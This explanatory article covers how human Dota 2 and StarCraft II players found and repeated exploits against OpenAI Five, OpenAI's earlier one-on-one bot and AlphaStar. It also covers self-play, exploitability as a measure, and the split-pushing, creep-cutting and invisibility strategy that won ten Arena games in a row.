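# How human players exploited OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

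## What were the two systems, and what counts as an exploit?

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar are computer programs that learned to play complex video games at the level of leading human players. The American company OpenAI built OpenAI Five for Dota 2, a team game. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, built AlphaStar for StarCraft II, a war game usually played one-on-one. Both programs had their best results in 2019. That April, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, two games to none, and by the autumn AlphaStar was rated in the top league of StarCraft II players.

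Human players still beat both systems. In the OpenAI Five Arena, a public test held from 18 to 21 April 2019, a few teams beat OpenAI Five repeatedly with one unusual strategy. AlphaStar lost an exhibition game that January to the professional Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, and later lost 29 of its last 90 games on the ladder, StarCraft II's ranked online matchmaking system. Some of these defeats came from flaws that an opponent could use again and again, but others were ordinary losses of the kind any strong player suffers. Telling them apart requires knowing the rules of both games and roughly how the programs chose their actions, as well as a definition of "exploit" that excludes the ordinary losses.

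### The two games

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero, with its own abilities. Each base contains a building called the Ancient, and the team that destroys the enemy's Ancient wins. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases. Towers along the lanes shoot at enemies within range. Waves of weak computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march down every lane throughout the game and attack whatever enemy unit or building they meet.

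Heroes start weak and grow stronger during the game. Kills and destroyed buildings bring gold, which buys items, and experience, which improves abilities. A hero who dies returns at the base after a wait, which leaves the team a player short, so the team that wins a battle can often destroy a tower. But a team can also take towers without winning battles. Creeps keep pushing in all three lanes, and a single hero helping a wave of them can destroy an undefended tower. Attacking buildings in several lanes at once while avoiding fights between whole teams is called split-pushing. The defenders must decide how many heroes to send back, and to which lane, with poor information, because the fog of war hides everything outside the view of their own units and buildings. A game takes about 45 minutes.

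StarCraft II also has fog of war, but here one player runs an entire economy and army. Each side begins with a small base and a few workers, who gather two resources, minerals and vespene gas. DeepMind and the game's maker, Blizzard, opened the game to AI researchers with the paper *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017). The paper reduces winning to four steps: accumulate resources, construct production buildings, amass an army and eliminate all of the opponent's buildings. The timing is difficult because minerals spent on more workers or a second base increase income only later, and leave the player with a smaller army until then.

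How much army a player needs depends on what the opponent is building, which the player can only find out by scouting, or sending a unit to look. Scouting matters because units counter one another. Soldiers who can only shoot at ground targets, for example, are useless against aircraft. An army that marches across the map leaves its own workers exposed to raids by a few fast or flying units, so players must divide their forces and their attention.

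Before the game, each player picks one of three races. The Terrans are human, the Zerg hatch their units from larvae (*SC2Arena and StarEvolve*, 2025), and the Protoss field powerful but costly units with regenerating shields. The races play so differently that most professionals specialise in one.

### The two programs

OpenAI Five was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It was recurrent, meaning that it carried a memory from one moment to the next, so its output depended on the game so far as well as the present situation. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes five copies of the network running side by side, one for each hero. The copies had identical parameters and nearly identical inputs, since a Dota team shares its vision, but each had its own memory and an input marking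 which hero it controlled. The game runs at 30 frames per second. On every fourth frame, each copy received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible state of the game, such as the health and position of units, and produced a probability for each available action, typically 8,000 to 80,000 of them. The program then picked one action at random according to those probabilities.

OpenAI Five played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes. OpenAI also removed several items that let a player temporarily control more than one unit, including those that create illusions (copies of a hero). Hand-written scripts, rather than the network, controlled the order in which heroes bought items and learned abilities, as well as the courier that delivers purchases. OpenAI Five beat OG under these limits. The limits gave human opponents fewer unusual tools to try when looking for weaknesses,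 and ruled out strategies that years of professional play had built around the missing heroes.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar learned in two stages. The network first learned to predict each action a human player would take next, using 971,000 recorded games by people in roughly the top 22% of players. Imitation alone was enough to rank it above 84% of players. It then trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to wins become more probable. During this stage, the researchers penalised the network for straying far from the human-like play it had started with and drew its opponents from a population of agents, a method called league training. Each race had its own network.

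Apart from the choice of maps, AlphaStar played the full game without simplified rules. The version that played on the ladder in 2019 could issue at most 22 actions in any five seconds, had to move a camera around the map as a person does, and reacted with a delay. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the company's announcement from January of that year, describes an earlier program that played only Protoss against Protoss, on a single map, with a zoomed-out view of everything its units could see. The program that lost to MaNa was a prototype with a camera and only seven days of training. A weakness in one version is therefore little evidence, by itself, of a weakness in the others.

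### Policies, self-play and the gaps they leave

Both networks are policies, which are learned rules that turn what a program has observed into its next action. During a game, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar only applied these rules. Chess and Go programs usually search as well, simulating many possible continuations before each move and comparing where they lead. Search needs a model of how the game will continue, and Vinyals and colleagues avoided search because such models are imperfect. Without it, a bad action can be caught only during training, because no simulation checks it during play.

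A frozen policy is one that no longer learns. AlphaStar's final ladder games used snapshots taken after 44 days of training. OpenAI Five learned only from games against versions of itself, so it did not learn from losses to humans. Each network's memory covers only the current game. A professional who falls for a trick will probably look for an answer before the next game, but a frozen policy cannot adapt. Its actions involve some chance, so the trick may not work every time, but it is as likely to work in the tenth game as in the first.

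Self-play is training in which a program plays against current and past copies of itself. The opposition improves along with the learner, and the supply of games never runs out. OpenAI (2019) put OpenAI Five's experience at about 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. But the program mostly practises the situations its copies tend to get into. If none of them ever sneaks past the army to attack an undefended building, the network gets no practice at defending it. Play that leads to situations the program rarely or never met in training is called out-of-distribution play. The network still produces an action in those situations, but little or no training has corrected it. Berner and colleagues gave this as their reason for the Arena, arguing that a win over one champion team did not show that OpenAI Five could cope with everything the human community might try. OpenAI had varied the heroes and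 items in its training games to broaden the program's experience, and AlphaStar's human replays served a similar purpose, but neither measure can cover every plan a person might think of.

More experience does not always help, because strategies in these games can be non-transitive: A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In a familiar cycle from real-time strategy games, an immediate attack kills an opponent who has spent everything on economic growth, moderate early defences stop the attack, and a player who spends everything on growth, if left alone, ends up with a far larger army than one who built defences. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October post that accompanied the research paper, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain what such cycles do to self-play. A program that favours rock will learn to play paper against itself, then scissors, then rock again. Each new version beats the last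 one, but the program makes no overall progress and forgets how to beat opponents it once beat easily.

How much cycles matter at the top level is disputed. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that games such as Dota and StarCraft contain enormous cycles. The proof uses hypothetical strategies that encode a number in their early moves, read the opponent's number, and then win or deliberately lose according to a list agreed in advance. Players who can exchange *n* bits before the result is settled can form a cycle of 2ⁿ strategies, and ten minutes of StarCraft or Dota leaves room for at least 36,000 bits. The paper acknowledges that nobody would play such strategies in earnest. Its more interesting claim is the hypothesis that the space of strategies is shaped like a spinning top, wide in the middle, where styles counter one another in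 many ways, and narrow at the tip, where skill decides nearly everything.

That picture has exceptions, and an odd strategy can sometimes beat even a program near the tip. Czarnecki and colleagues mention the exploits that people found in OpenAI Five as a sign that learning algorithms can suffer more from cycles than humans do. Stronger evidence came later from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, even though the opponent itself lost to amateurs. So a cycle can include even the strongest players, at least when one of the players is a frozen program.

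### Exploitability

Game theory has a measure for the worst that can happen to a fixed policy. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. In a game that treats both sides alike, two perfect players each expect to score 0.5. The exploitability of a policy is the expected score of the best possible opponent against it, minus one half:

exploitability(π) = max S(σ, π) − 0.5

Here π is the fixed policy, S(σ, π) is the average score of an opponent σ against it, and the maximum is over all possible opponents. The opponent that reaches the maximum is called the best response. If a game's two sides differ, as the two corners of the Dota map do, the average is taken over both. The value ranges from 0, for a policy that no opponent can beat on average, to 0.5, for a policy that some opponent beats every time.

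Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose a program plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who has noticed this can choose among three simple replies:

| Reply | Against rock (50%) | Against paper (25%) | Against scissors (25%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always paper | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.625 |
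| Always scissors | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

Always playing paper scores 0.625. Mixing the replies cannot do better, because a mixture's score is an average of the numbers in the last column. The program's exploitability is therefore 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. Always playing paper does well only because it fits this program's habit, and it is a bad policy in general. An opponent who notices it can switch to scissors and win every game, so its own exploitability is 0.5.

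Nobody can do this calculation for large games. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe an exact answer as barely feasible for a two-player form of limit poker with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. Dota 2 and StarCraft II are also far out of reach. Researchers can still get a lower bound, because the best possible opponent does at least as well as any opponent they find. If a team wins nine games in ten against a program in the long run, the program's exploitability is at least 0.4. A program that has never lost may still be exploitable by an opponent it hasn't played.

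Exploitability also doesn't measure how well a program generally plays, as Timbers and colleagues illustrate with chess. A strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play and a program that resigns every game both have the maximum exploitability. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a player has a hidden flaw or is simply weak. For example, a StarCraft beginner is highly exploitable even though opponents don't need a trick to win.

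### Telling an exploit from an ordinary loss

An exploit is a repeatable way to beat a program by taking advantage of a specific flaw in it rather than by playing better in general. This definition gives three tests.

A win counts as an exploit only if it is repeatable. Upsets happen in any game with hidden information and some luck. A player with a 5% chance of winning each game has a 64% chance of winning at least one in twenty, so when thousands of teams play one program, a few single wins are weak evidence of an exploit. A run of wins by the same team with the same plan is much harder to attribute to luck. Arena teams knew they were playing OpenAI Five and could try the same idea again, whereas AlphaStar played its ladder games under anonymous accounts. Vinyals and colleagues note that their ladder test did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would withstand repeated attempts to exploit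 it.

Repeated wins alone do not show an exploit, since a better player also wins repeatedly. OpenAI made this distinction when it announced the Arena and asked how far OpenAI Five was "exploitable or can otherwise be reliably beaten". In an exploit, the win must also depend on a specific, recognisable mistake by the program. The clearest test is to repair the mistake and play again. Wang and colleagues did this with one of their attacks on KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attack lured KataGo into passing too early, while it was behind on points. When the researchers barred such early passes, the attack stopped working. KataGo was otherwise about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unrepaired version. Outsiders could not repair OpenAI Five or AlphaStar in this way, so the evidence for a flaw in either system has to come from replays and players'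 reports.

Finally, the plan should fail against a human about as strong as the program. Wang and colleagues relied on this test most. They looked for a cycle in which the attacker beats the program, the program beats some ordinary opponent, and that opponent beats the attacker, because a player who was simply better at Go would not lose to the ordinary opponent. The test is harder to apply when the winner is human. MaNa would beat nearly everyone whatever plan he chose, so we have to ask whether the same plan would work against another professional. Often the best available evidence is whether strong players use it against each other. The test also excludes ordinary clashes of style. Czarnecki and colleagues point out that players of equal skill can have lopsided records against one another because one's habits happen to suit the other. A win that takes advantage of a habit good human players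 share does not count as an exploit.

AlphaStar was not superhuman. Its final ratings placed it above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on a European server, which still leaves well over a hundred people at its level or higher. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional who worked with DeepMind on the project, said that its control "doesn't feel superhuman". A player with the same rating should beat it about half the time, and a stronger player more often, so a loss to a stronger player doesn't prove an exploit. OpenAI Five, by contrast, had just beaten the world champions at its reduced version of Dota. When a team well below that level beats it several times in a row, better all-round play is an unlikely explanation.

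## How were earlier Dota bots beaten, and what did more training change?

Two years before the Arena, visitors to a tournament found exploits in an OpenAI program that played Dota one-on-one and had just beaten some of the best professionals. Early versions of OpenAI Five, which played in teams of five, also lost in August 2018, though mostly to very strong teams and for more ordinary reasons than exploits. OpenAI then trained OpenAI Five for another eight months, and it stopped losing to professionals.

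### The one-on-one bot of 2017

In one-on-one Dota, two players meet in the middle lane, and the first to kill the opponent twice or destroy a tower wins. OpenAI brought a bot for this format to The International, the annual Dota 2 world championship, in August 2017. Both sides played the same hero, Shadow Fiend. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists the bot's results from that week: 10–0 against Artour "Arteezy" Babaev, 6–0 against Syed "Sumail" Hassan and 2–0 against the former world champion Danil "Dendi" Ishutin.

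OpenAI's Dota agents struggled against unfamiliar opponents from the start. In March 2017 the first learned agent practised a simple duel on a circular island. It beat scripted opponents but got confused against people. OpenAI researcher Jonathan Raiman explained in Synced's *OpenAI's Long Pursuit of Dota 2 Mastery* (2018) that humans moved in ways the agent had not met in training. The team began to vary the health, speed and starting level of units at random during training, and the agent started to beat people. Later, a test player kept beating the one-on-one bot but began to lose after the team added more randomisation, according to OpenAI (2018).

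Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, described a semi-professional tester in The Outline's *Researchers want to make an AI that can destroy human beings*. The tester beat the bot every time and attributed his wins to its strange habits. A week later he lost, and he never won again, even though the bot still had those habits. So an action that looks foolish is not necessarily a weakness an opponent can exploit.

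The professional player Pajkatt won one of his three games against the bot with the help of an early magic wand. The wand stores charges when nearby enemies cast spells, and its owner can use the charges to recover health. OpenAI had given the bot a few dozen item builds, the sets of items a player buys, and none of them included an early wand. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never fought anyone who had a wand so early. Pajkatt baited it into attacking, then healed himself with the wand and other items. OpenAI added his item build to the training list, and within four days the bot beat Arteezy, Sumail and Dendi. Those wins are only indirect evidence that the added build fixed the weakness, because none was a rematch with Pajkatt and the bot had also improved in other ways by then.

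More self-play could also produce new problems. Two days after Pajkatt's win, the latest version played very well overall but lost a lot of health in the first wave of creeps. It had learned to bait other copies of itself into attacking too eagerly. While further self-play taught the copies to counter the bait, OpenAI used the older version for the first wave and the newer one for the rest of the game.

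OpenAI also let visitors at The International try to beat the bot by any means they liked. The visitors played more than 1,000 games. Valve, the maker of Dota 2, offered 50 sets of cosmetic items as prizes for beating the bot, and htxt (2017), a South African technology site, reported that winners had claimed all 50 by the end of the night. Successful players used three main methods.

One way players beat the bot was creep pulling. A player went between the bot's second and third towers just as its new creeps appeared and got them to give chase. After several waves, dozens of creeps were following the player around the map instead of holding the lane. The player's own creeps could then reach the bot's tower and wear it down, so the player won without having to outfight the bot.

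Another method was to buy two cheap items: orb of venom, which slows an enemy with each attack, and wind lace, which makes its owner faster. This gave the player a large speed advantage at the start of the game, enough to quickly chase the bot down for a first kill. The player then had to use that lead to get the second kill.

The last method relied on Shadow Fiend's main spell, Shadowraze, which damages a small area at a fixed distance in front of the hero. Several players rated between 6,000 and 7,000 MMR landed three to five razes in quick succession, which took a lot of skill, and killed the bot while both heroes were still at level one.

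Creep pulling and the speed items fit the definition of an exploit well. Different people could repeat them, and they worked because the bot kept responding badly to the same unfamiliar situation. The razes are a less clear case, because good players also try to land them on each other. Still, the players who beat the bot with razes were far below Arteezy, who was rated around 10,000 and had lost all ten of his games. Some tricks failed, including sending a courier at the bot to distract it.

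OpenAI expected to fix these weaknesses much as it had fixed the wand problem, by adding the missing situations to training. It also warned that in the five-player game "such issues aren't exploits at all", because a program there would routinely have to cope with strange situations.

### The five-player losses of August 2018

OpenAI Five was a separate and more ambitious system, though it reused the random variations from the one-on-one bot's training. Berner and colleagues list its major matches, with the length of each game in minutes and seconds:

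| Date | Opponent | Games OpenAI Five won | Games it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 21:38, 24:56 | 35:47 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 17:00 | 48:46, 38:55 |
| 22 August 2018 | paiN Gaming | – | 52:29 |
| 23 August 2018 | Chinese veterans | – | 45:44 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 48:57, 48:16, 31:33 | – |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 24:29, 25:08, 27:36, 25:30 | – |
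| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 17:11, 31:33, 28:16 | – |
| 13 April 2019 | OG | 38:18, 20:51 | – |

The loss on 5 August was closer to a handicap game than to an exploit. Teams normally take turns choosing heroes, and in the first two games OpenAI's software searched for the line-up with the best predicted chance of winning. In the third game the audience chose OpenAI Five's heroes and deliberately gave it a bad set. OpenAI (2018) reported that the network's predicted chance of winning was 2.9% before the start and peaked at 17%. The network had learned to make these forecasts from self-play, so 2.9% means roughly that OpenAI Five would also have lost to a copy of itself that had the other heroes. Synced described the line-up as exploiting a weakness in the bots, but the humans didn't need to discover anything about how OpenAI Five played, and in a normal game they could not have picked its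 heroes.

The series against Team Secret four days later is a better candidate. Secret surrendered the first game after 17 minutes and then won the next two. Brockman wrote, in a post quoted in The Register's *OpenAI bots smashed in their first clash against human Dota 2 pros* (2018), that OpenAI Five had won the first game "as Secret adjusted to Five's playstyle". A frozen policy cannot adjust in return between games. But Secret ranked fourth on the professional circuit and might have won simply by playing better once its initial surprise had worn off. Without an account of what Secret changed, its wins cannot be traced to a specific flaw in OpenAI Five.

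In the same post, Brockman mentioned that OpenAI Five had lost to several non-professional teams the week before The International. Losses to weaker players would normally be better evidence of an exploit, but these are hard to interpret because OpenAI was changing an important rule at the time. Until mid-August, each hero had its own indestructible courier, which kept delivering healing items so the hero could keep attacking without returning to base. OpenAI replaced these with one courier per team, which the enemy could kill. This made the game more like the one professionals play, but it also took away the steady healing that supported OpenAI Five's aggressive style. Synced reported that the switch temporarily made the bots worse.

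The program had trained with the single courier for only six days when it played at The International in Vancouver. But in *The International 2018* (2018), OpenAI doubted that the courier explained the two losses there, and blamed too little training, bugs and the remaining scripted parts. The opponents were also strong. paiN Gaming was among the top 18 teams in the world, and the Chinese side consisted of famous veterans, three of whom had played together on a competitive team. Brockman told The Outline that OpenAI had estimated its chance of winning at 30–40%.

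Accounts of the two games describe the bots as weak at strategy. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018) noted that the bots kept pace in kills but rarely in gold, and fell behind when they had to move around the map and take objectives. The Wire reported that the bots' heroes stayed together when they should have spread out, which left openings for the humans. The games researcher Mike Cook, quoted by TechRadar (2018), said the bots played very well from moment to moment but were bad at large-scale decisions.

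According to Synced, OpenAI Five wasted time checking the health of Roshan, a powerful monster whose death brings a large reward. This habit may have come from an earlier fix. Early versions of the bots had learned never to go near Roshan, so OpenAI varied its health at random in training to make it sometimes easy to kill. The Register saw the bots lingering outside Roshan's lair during the paiN game, while the rest of the map was open to the humans.

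Berner and colleagues describe a broader weakness in the early versions, which concentrated on large group fights instead of gathering resources for later. If that brought an early advantage, they often won in under 20 minutes. But if opponents avoided early fights, the program could fall far behind, and it "had no way to recover". The game lengths in the table fit this description, since all three of OpenAI Five's wins in August 2018 took less than 25 minutes and all five losses took more than 35. Surrenders exaggerate the difference in length, however, because the human teams gave up in all three games they lost, whereas OpenAI Five always played on.

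Most of these losses therefore look like ordinary defeats. Avoiding early fights and building up an economy is also a standard plan against an aggressive human team, and recovering from a bad start is part of general skill at Dota. Still, a team that had learned about the weakness could plan a whole match around it. The clearest sign of exploits is PC Gamer's report that both human teams in Vancouver spent some time trapping bots in situations the bots had not learned to escape. The report treats these episodes as teasing, though, and they do not seem to have decided either game.

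In an online discussion of the Vancouver games, the pseudonymous writer gwern (2018) pointed to the program's "inexplicable blindspots" and asked whether fixing one weakness through more training would just make another appear. Brockman responded to such doubts by saying that the program's learning curves had not yet levelled off.

### Eight more months of training

Brockman was right about strength. After Vancouver, OpenAI Five won all twelve of the games in the table. It first beat Team Lithium only six weeks later, with the single courier. Two of those three games used the preset line-ups from The International and lasted more than 48 minutes each, so the program could now win long games. Its style had also changed by then. Berner and colleagues write that later versions avoided fights and gathered resources when they were behind.

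OpenAI attributed the improvement to eight times more training compute than the version at The International had used. The one-on-one bot had used 8 petaflop/s-days of compute, the five-player version of 5 August 2018 had used 35, and the version that played OG had used about 770. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. Self-play experience grew by a smaller factor, from about 10,000 years to 45,000, partly because OpenAI had enlarged the network from 44 million parameters to 157 million just after The International.

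Besides using more compute, the program trained for months with the single courier, received new information about the state of the game, and began deciding whether to spend gold to revive a dead hero immediately, which scripts had previously decided. No experiment separated the effect of compute from the effects of these other changes.

OpenAI tested the result publicly in a match against OG on 13 April 2019. In the first game, OpenAI Five lost three heroes in close succession after about five minutes, and OG led by 19 kills to 16 after 18 minutes. OpenAI Five then killed three of OG's heroes in a row, gathered its team in the middle lane and took control of the game. It won the second game in less than 21 minutes. Despite their title, OG were no longer the top-ranked team. In a blog post the next day, Irpan (2019) cited a ranking that put them eleventh, but thought this mattered little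 because OpenAI Five had also beaten other professional teams.

The version that beat OG also won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International. OpenAI acknowledged that this comparison favours the newer version, because both had to play on the then-current release of Dota 2 and only the newer one had trained on it. The true gap in skill was probably smaller, but twelve straight wins over professionals leave little doubt that it was still large.

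The 99.9% figure is much weaker evidence of resistance to new strategies. It shows that the 2018 version was almost maximally exploitable under the test conditions, but it puts no upper limit on how exploitable the 2019 version was. The 2018 version was a particularly poor stand-in for an inventive human because it had learned from the same kind of self-play as the 2019 version and shared many of its habits, including a tendency to take large group fights.

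The ratings OpenAI used during training have the same limitation. The researchers rated a new version by playing it against 83 reference programs of known strength, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. These ratings are good for tracking training progress, but they cannot reveal a weakness that none of the 83 programs can exploit.

### Rerun

OpenAI Five had learned while its developers kept changing the rules, the inputs and the network. To find out how it would have done without these interruptions, Berner and colleagues began training a new agent, Rerun, from scratch in May 2019, using the final setup throughout. After two months, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. It had used 150 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original's compute. The researchers stopped there, although they believed it would have kept improving.

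Rerun beat OpenAI Five with much less compute, which suggests that compute alone does not explain the progress. Its result also means that OpenAI Five's exploitability was at least 0.48, but Rerun probably won because it was stronger overall rather than by exploiting OpenAI Five. It learned by playing against versions of itself, not by looking for flaws in its opponent.

No one knows whether Rerun was also harder for humans to exploit, because its training began almost a month after the Arena closed and OpenAI never opened it to the public. It might have shared OpenAI Five's weaknesses or had others, since even a nearly identical training method could run into different trouble the second time. Rerun's skill began to fall when it started using the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that its owner drops on death and enemies can pick up. OpenAI Five had learned to use the item without this problem,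 but Rerun kept improving only when the researchers repeated the run with the item banned.

OG's players thought OpenAI Five still had weaknesses they could learn to exploit. Johan "N0tail" Sundstein said after the match that they had needed to split the bots up and "exploit their flaws", according to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros*. In an interview quoted by Irpan, he was sure OG would win at least one game out of five, and believed that over 50 games they would start winning very reliably. The match had only two games, so OG had little chance to test this. Irpan expected somebody in the Arena to find a strategy the program could not handle, because the number of people trying would matter more than their skill. The Arena opened four days later, and a few teams found such a strategy.

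## How did human teams beat OpenAI Five in the Arena?

Twenty-nine human teams beat OpenAI Five at least once in the Arena, and one of them won ten games in a row. That team spread its players across the map, stayed out of big fights and attacked buildings while OpenAI Five's heroes were elsewhere. Its streak is the best evidence that people could exploit the version of the program that had beaten OG. The first team to win, the Thai professionals Alpha Red, seems to have won a more ordinary game.

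### The test

The Arena opened at 6 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 18 April 2019 and closed just before midnight on Sunday, about 78 hours later. In its announcement, OpenAI said that clever strategies had worked against its one-on-one bot, and that it didn't know how far the same was true of OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues later described the aim as finding out whether "creative or out-of-distribution play" could exploit the program consistently. Teams could play more than once, which mattered because a single surprising win would not have shown that a strategy worked consistently.

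Anyone could register for the Arena. In cooperative mode, people played with bots as teammates. In competitive mode, five humans played against all five bots. About 15,000 people tried it, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. A public leaderboard showed which teams had won.

The teams played the same restricted version of Dota 2 as OG, with 17 heroes and no illusions. According to Player.One, neither side could ban heroes, which teams normally do to deny their opponents a favourite. The restrictions helped OpenAI Five choose its heroes. Irpan calculated that 17 heroes allow about 9.8 million combinations of line-ups, few enough for a computer to evaluate them all. If the Arena used the same selection method as the matches of August 2018, human teams were unlikely to gain an advantage before the game began.

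The human teams had the advantage of playing against a frozen policy. WIN.gg reports that OpenAI had switched off learning, so every team met the same version. Packt Hub, a technology site, claimed that the bots kept learning from their games, correcting a player who had written on Reddit that "the bots are locked, they are not learning, but we humans are". The player was probably right, because OpenAI Five trained only on games against itself. The confusion may have arisen because this training continued in the background. Berner and colleagues report that the program's total compute rose from 770 petaflop/s-days when it played OG to 820 when OpenAI turned it off on 22 April, the day after the Arena closed.

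Players searched for weaknesses together. ONE Esports describes Reddit threads and Discord servers devoted to beating the bots, and OpenAI's developers answered questions in their own Reddit session. Many players also streamed their games, so others could see what worked. In GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, Brockman described the community as "cataloging every weakness." Because the policy was frozen, a trick found on Thursday night would still work on Sunday, and WIN.gg noted that teams repeated whatever had worked best for them.

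Most teams did not spend long looking for a way to beat OpenAI Five, however. The 3,193 teams played 7,257 competitive games, or 2.3 each on average. That was enough to try an idea or two, but not to develop a plan, see where it failed and practise a better one.

### The results

OpenAI Five won 7,215 of the games and lost 42. This is the source of its well-known win rate of 99.4%, but in 3,140 of those wins the humans left before the end. Some left as soon as both sides had picked their heroes, because they didn't like the match-up. OpenAI Five never gave up a game, so Berner and colleagues counted every abandoned game as a win for the program, though they acknowledge that a few probably ended for technical or personal reasons. The human success rate therefore depends on which games are included:

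| Games included | Number of games | Human wins | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 7,257 | 42 | 0.6% |
| Completed games | 4,117 | 42 | 1.0% |
| Games by teams that won at least once | about 175 | 42 | 24% |

Humans won 1.0% of the completed games, but that probably overstates their chances, because players mostly abandoned games they were losing. If they would have lost all the abandoned games anyway, 0.6% is the better estimate. GamesBeat credited OpenAI Five with 4,075 wins, which excludes the abandoned games, but gave its win rate as 99.4%, which includes them. Its win rate in completed games was 99.0%.

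The 24% also comes from GamesBeat. If it is the combined record of the 29 winning teams, they played about 175 games, or six each, so they were more persistent than most. But the figure overstates their chances of winning, because it leaves out equally good teams that never won. A team that got lucky in its only game would count as having a perfect record.

Most of the winners were very good at Dota. Their average rating was 6,500 MMR, GamesBeat reports, and 63% held the game's top rank, Immortal. OpenAI put a rating of 5,000 at about the 95th percentile of players. Irpan had imagined a million teams rated 3,000 who would "have to win eventually". Teams with that rating can't have won many of the 42 games, though the large number of attempts may well have helped.

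The first win came after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the test. After 1,000 games, according to WIN.gg, only three teams had won. The other 26 got their first win in the remaining 6,257 games, or about four new winning teams per thousand games. The pace rose only slightly, despite everything players had shared by then. By the end of the night at The International in 2017, visitors had won all 50 prizes for beating the one-on-one bot. Nobody in the Arena seems to have found a trick that an ordinary team could copy as easily.

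Press accounts disagree on how many teams won several games in a row. GamesBeat lists four teams with two consecutive wins, three with three and one with ten. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) mentions three teams with three wins besides the team that won ten. Neither account fits the totals from Berner and colleagues, in which 29 teams won 42 games. If each of the remaining teams won at least once, GamesBeat's list, read as eight separate teams, would require at least 48 wins in total, and Engadget's would require at least 44.

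The discrepancy may come from different ways of counting teams. GamesBeat counted 115 individual winners, but 29 teams of five have 145 places, so some people presumably won with more than one group of teammates. Reporters who treated overlapping groups as one team would have counted fewer winning teams and more repeat wins, and Player.One does report only 22 winning teams. Under either count, only one team won more than a handful of games.

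### How one team won ten games in a row

Player.One identifies that team's leader only by the username "ainodehna". ONE Esports describes the main parts of the team's plan, but does not name the heroes it used or describe the games one by one. The plan makes most sense when compared with how OpenAI Five tended to play.

Dotabuff (2019), a Dota statistics site, analysed the program's style in its games against OG. From about level nine, OpenAI Five paid gold to revive most of its heroes as soon as they died, a move called buyback that human players usually save for emergencies. OpenAI Five could afford this because it spread its gold fairly evenly among its heroes, and it kept the team ready to fight at almost any moment. It also kept its lanes "pushed out", with its creeps far forward and threatening the enemy's towers.

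Fighting OpenAI Five head-on was a bad idea. Each bot received all the visible game information at every step, while a human has to click around the map to see parts of it. Berner and colleagues measured an average reaction time of 217 milliseconds, a little faster than the roughly 250 typical of people. They also found the bots very good at judging when a badly wounded hero could still risk an attack. Dotabuff likewise attributed much of the victory over OG to correct split-second judgments, such as which enemy to attack first and how long a hero could survive.

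The ten-win team avoided these fights by split-pushing, so OpenAI Five's good decisions in fights were of little use. If OpenAI Five gathered its heroes in one lane, players could attack towers in the other two. If it sent heroes back to defend, the attackers could leave and start again elsewhere.

Split-pushing alone leaves a team's own base open to attack. The team dealt with this by cutting creeps, which means killing an enemy wave far from the buildings it was marching towards. This takes advantage of a rule that players call backdoor protection. When no enemy creeps are nearby, all but the outermost buildings take less damage and quickly recover health. The rule is meant to stop heroes from sneaking past the defenders and destroying a base on their own. Attackers normally arrive with a wave of creeps, which switches the protection off.

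Suppose OpenAI Five's five heroes go down the middle lane together to attack a tower deep in human territory. If a human player has already killed the creeps that should have arrived with them, the tower keeps its protection and the attack takes far longer. The bots must then wait for another wave or leave having gained little. Meanwhile, the humans' creeps are advancing in the other lanes, where a player can join them to attack a tower whose protection is off.

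Cutting creeps also helped the attack, because a wave that meets no enemy creeps keeps walking until it reaches a building. Creep pulling, the trick that beat the one-on-one bot in 2017, similarly cleared the bot's creeps out of the way of the player's own.

A player who cuts creeps or attacks a tower alone is an easy target for a gank, an ambush by several enemy heroes. The team countered this with invisibility, which some heroes have as an ability and others can get from items. Enemies can't attack an invisible hero unless they can reveal it, for example by buying sentry wards and placing them on the ground nearby. According to ONE Esports, OpenAI Five had not properly learned to deal with invisibility, so the players could use it to escape ganks and to attack a building and run away.

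The last part of the plan was a quick attack on the Ancient, which nobody can damage until the towers guarding it have fallen. The players had bought items that helped them damage buildings quickly. Such items can be a poor choice for a team that expects many fights, but this team was trying to avoid fights. Once the Ancient was exposed, OpenAI Five was too slow to protect it, and the humans destroyed it.

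OpenAI Five did not return to its base in time, even though Dota heroes can use a scroll to teleport to one of their own buildings within a few seconds. Dotabuff describes the program doing this routinely after a buyback.

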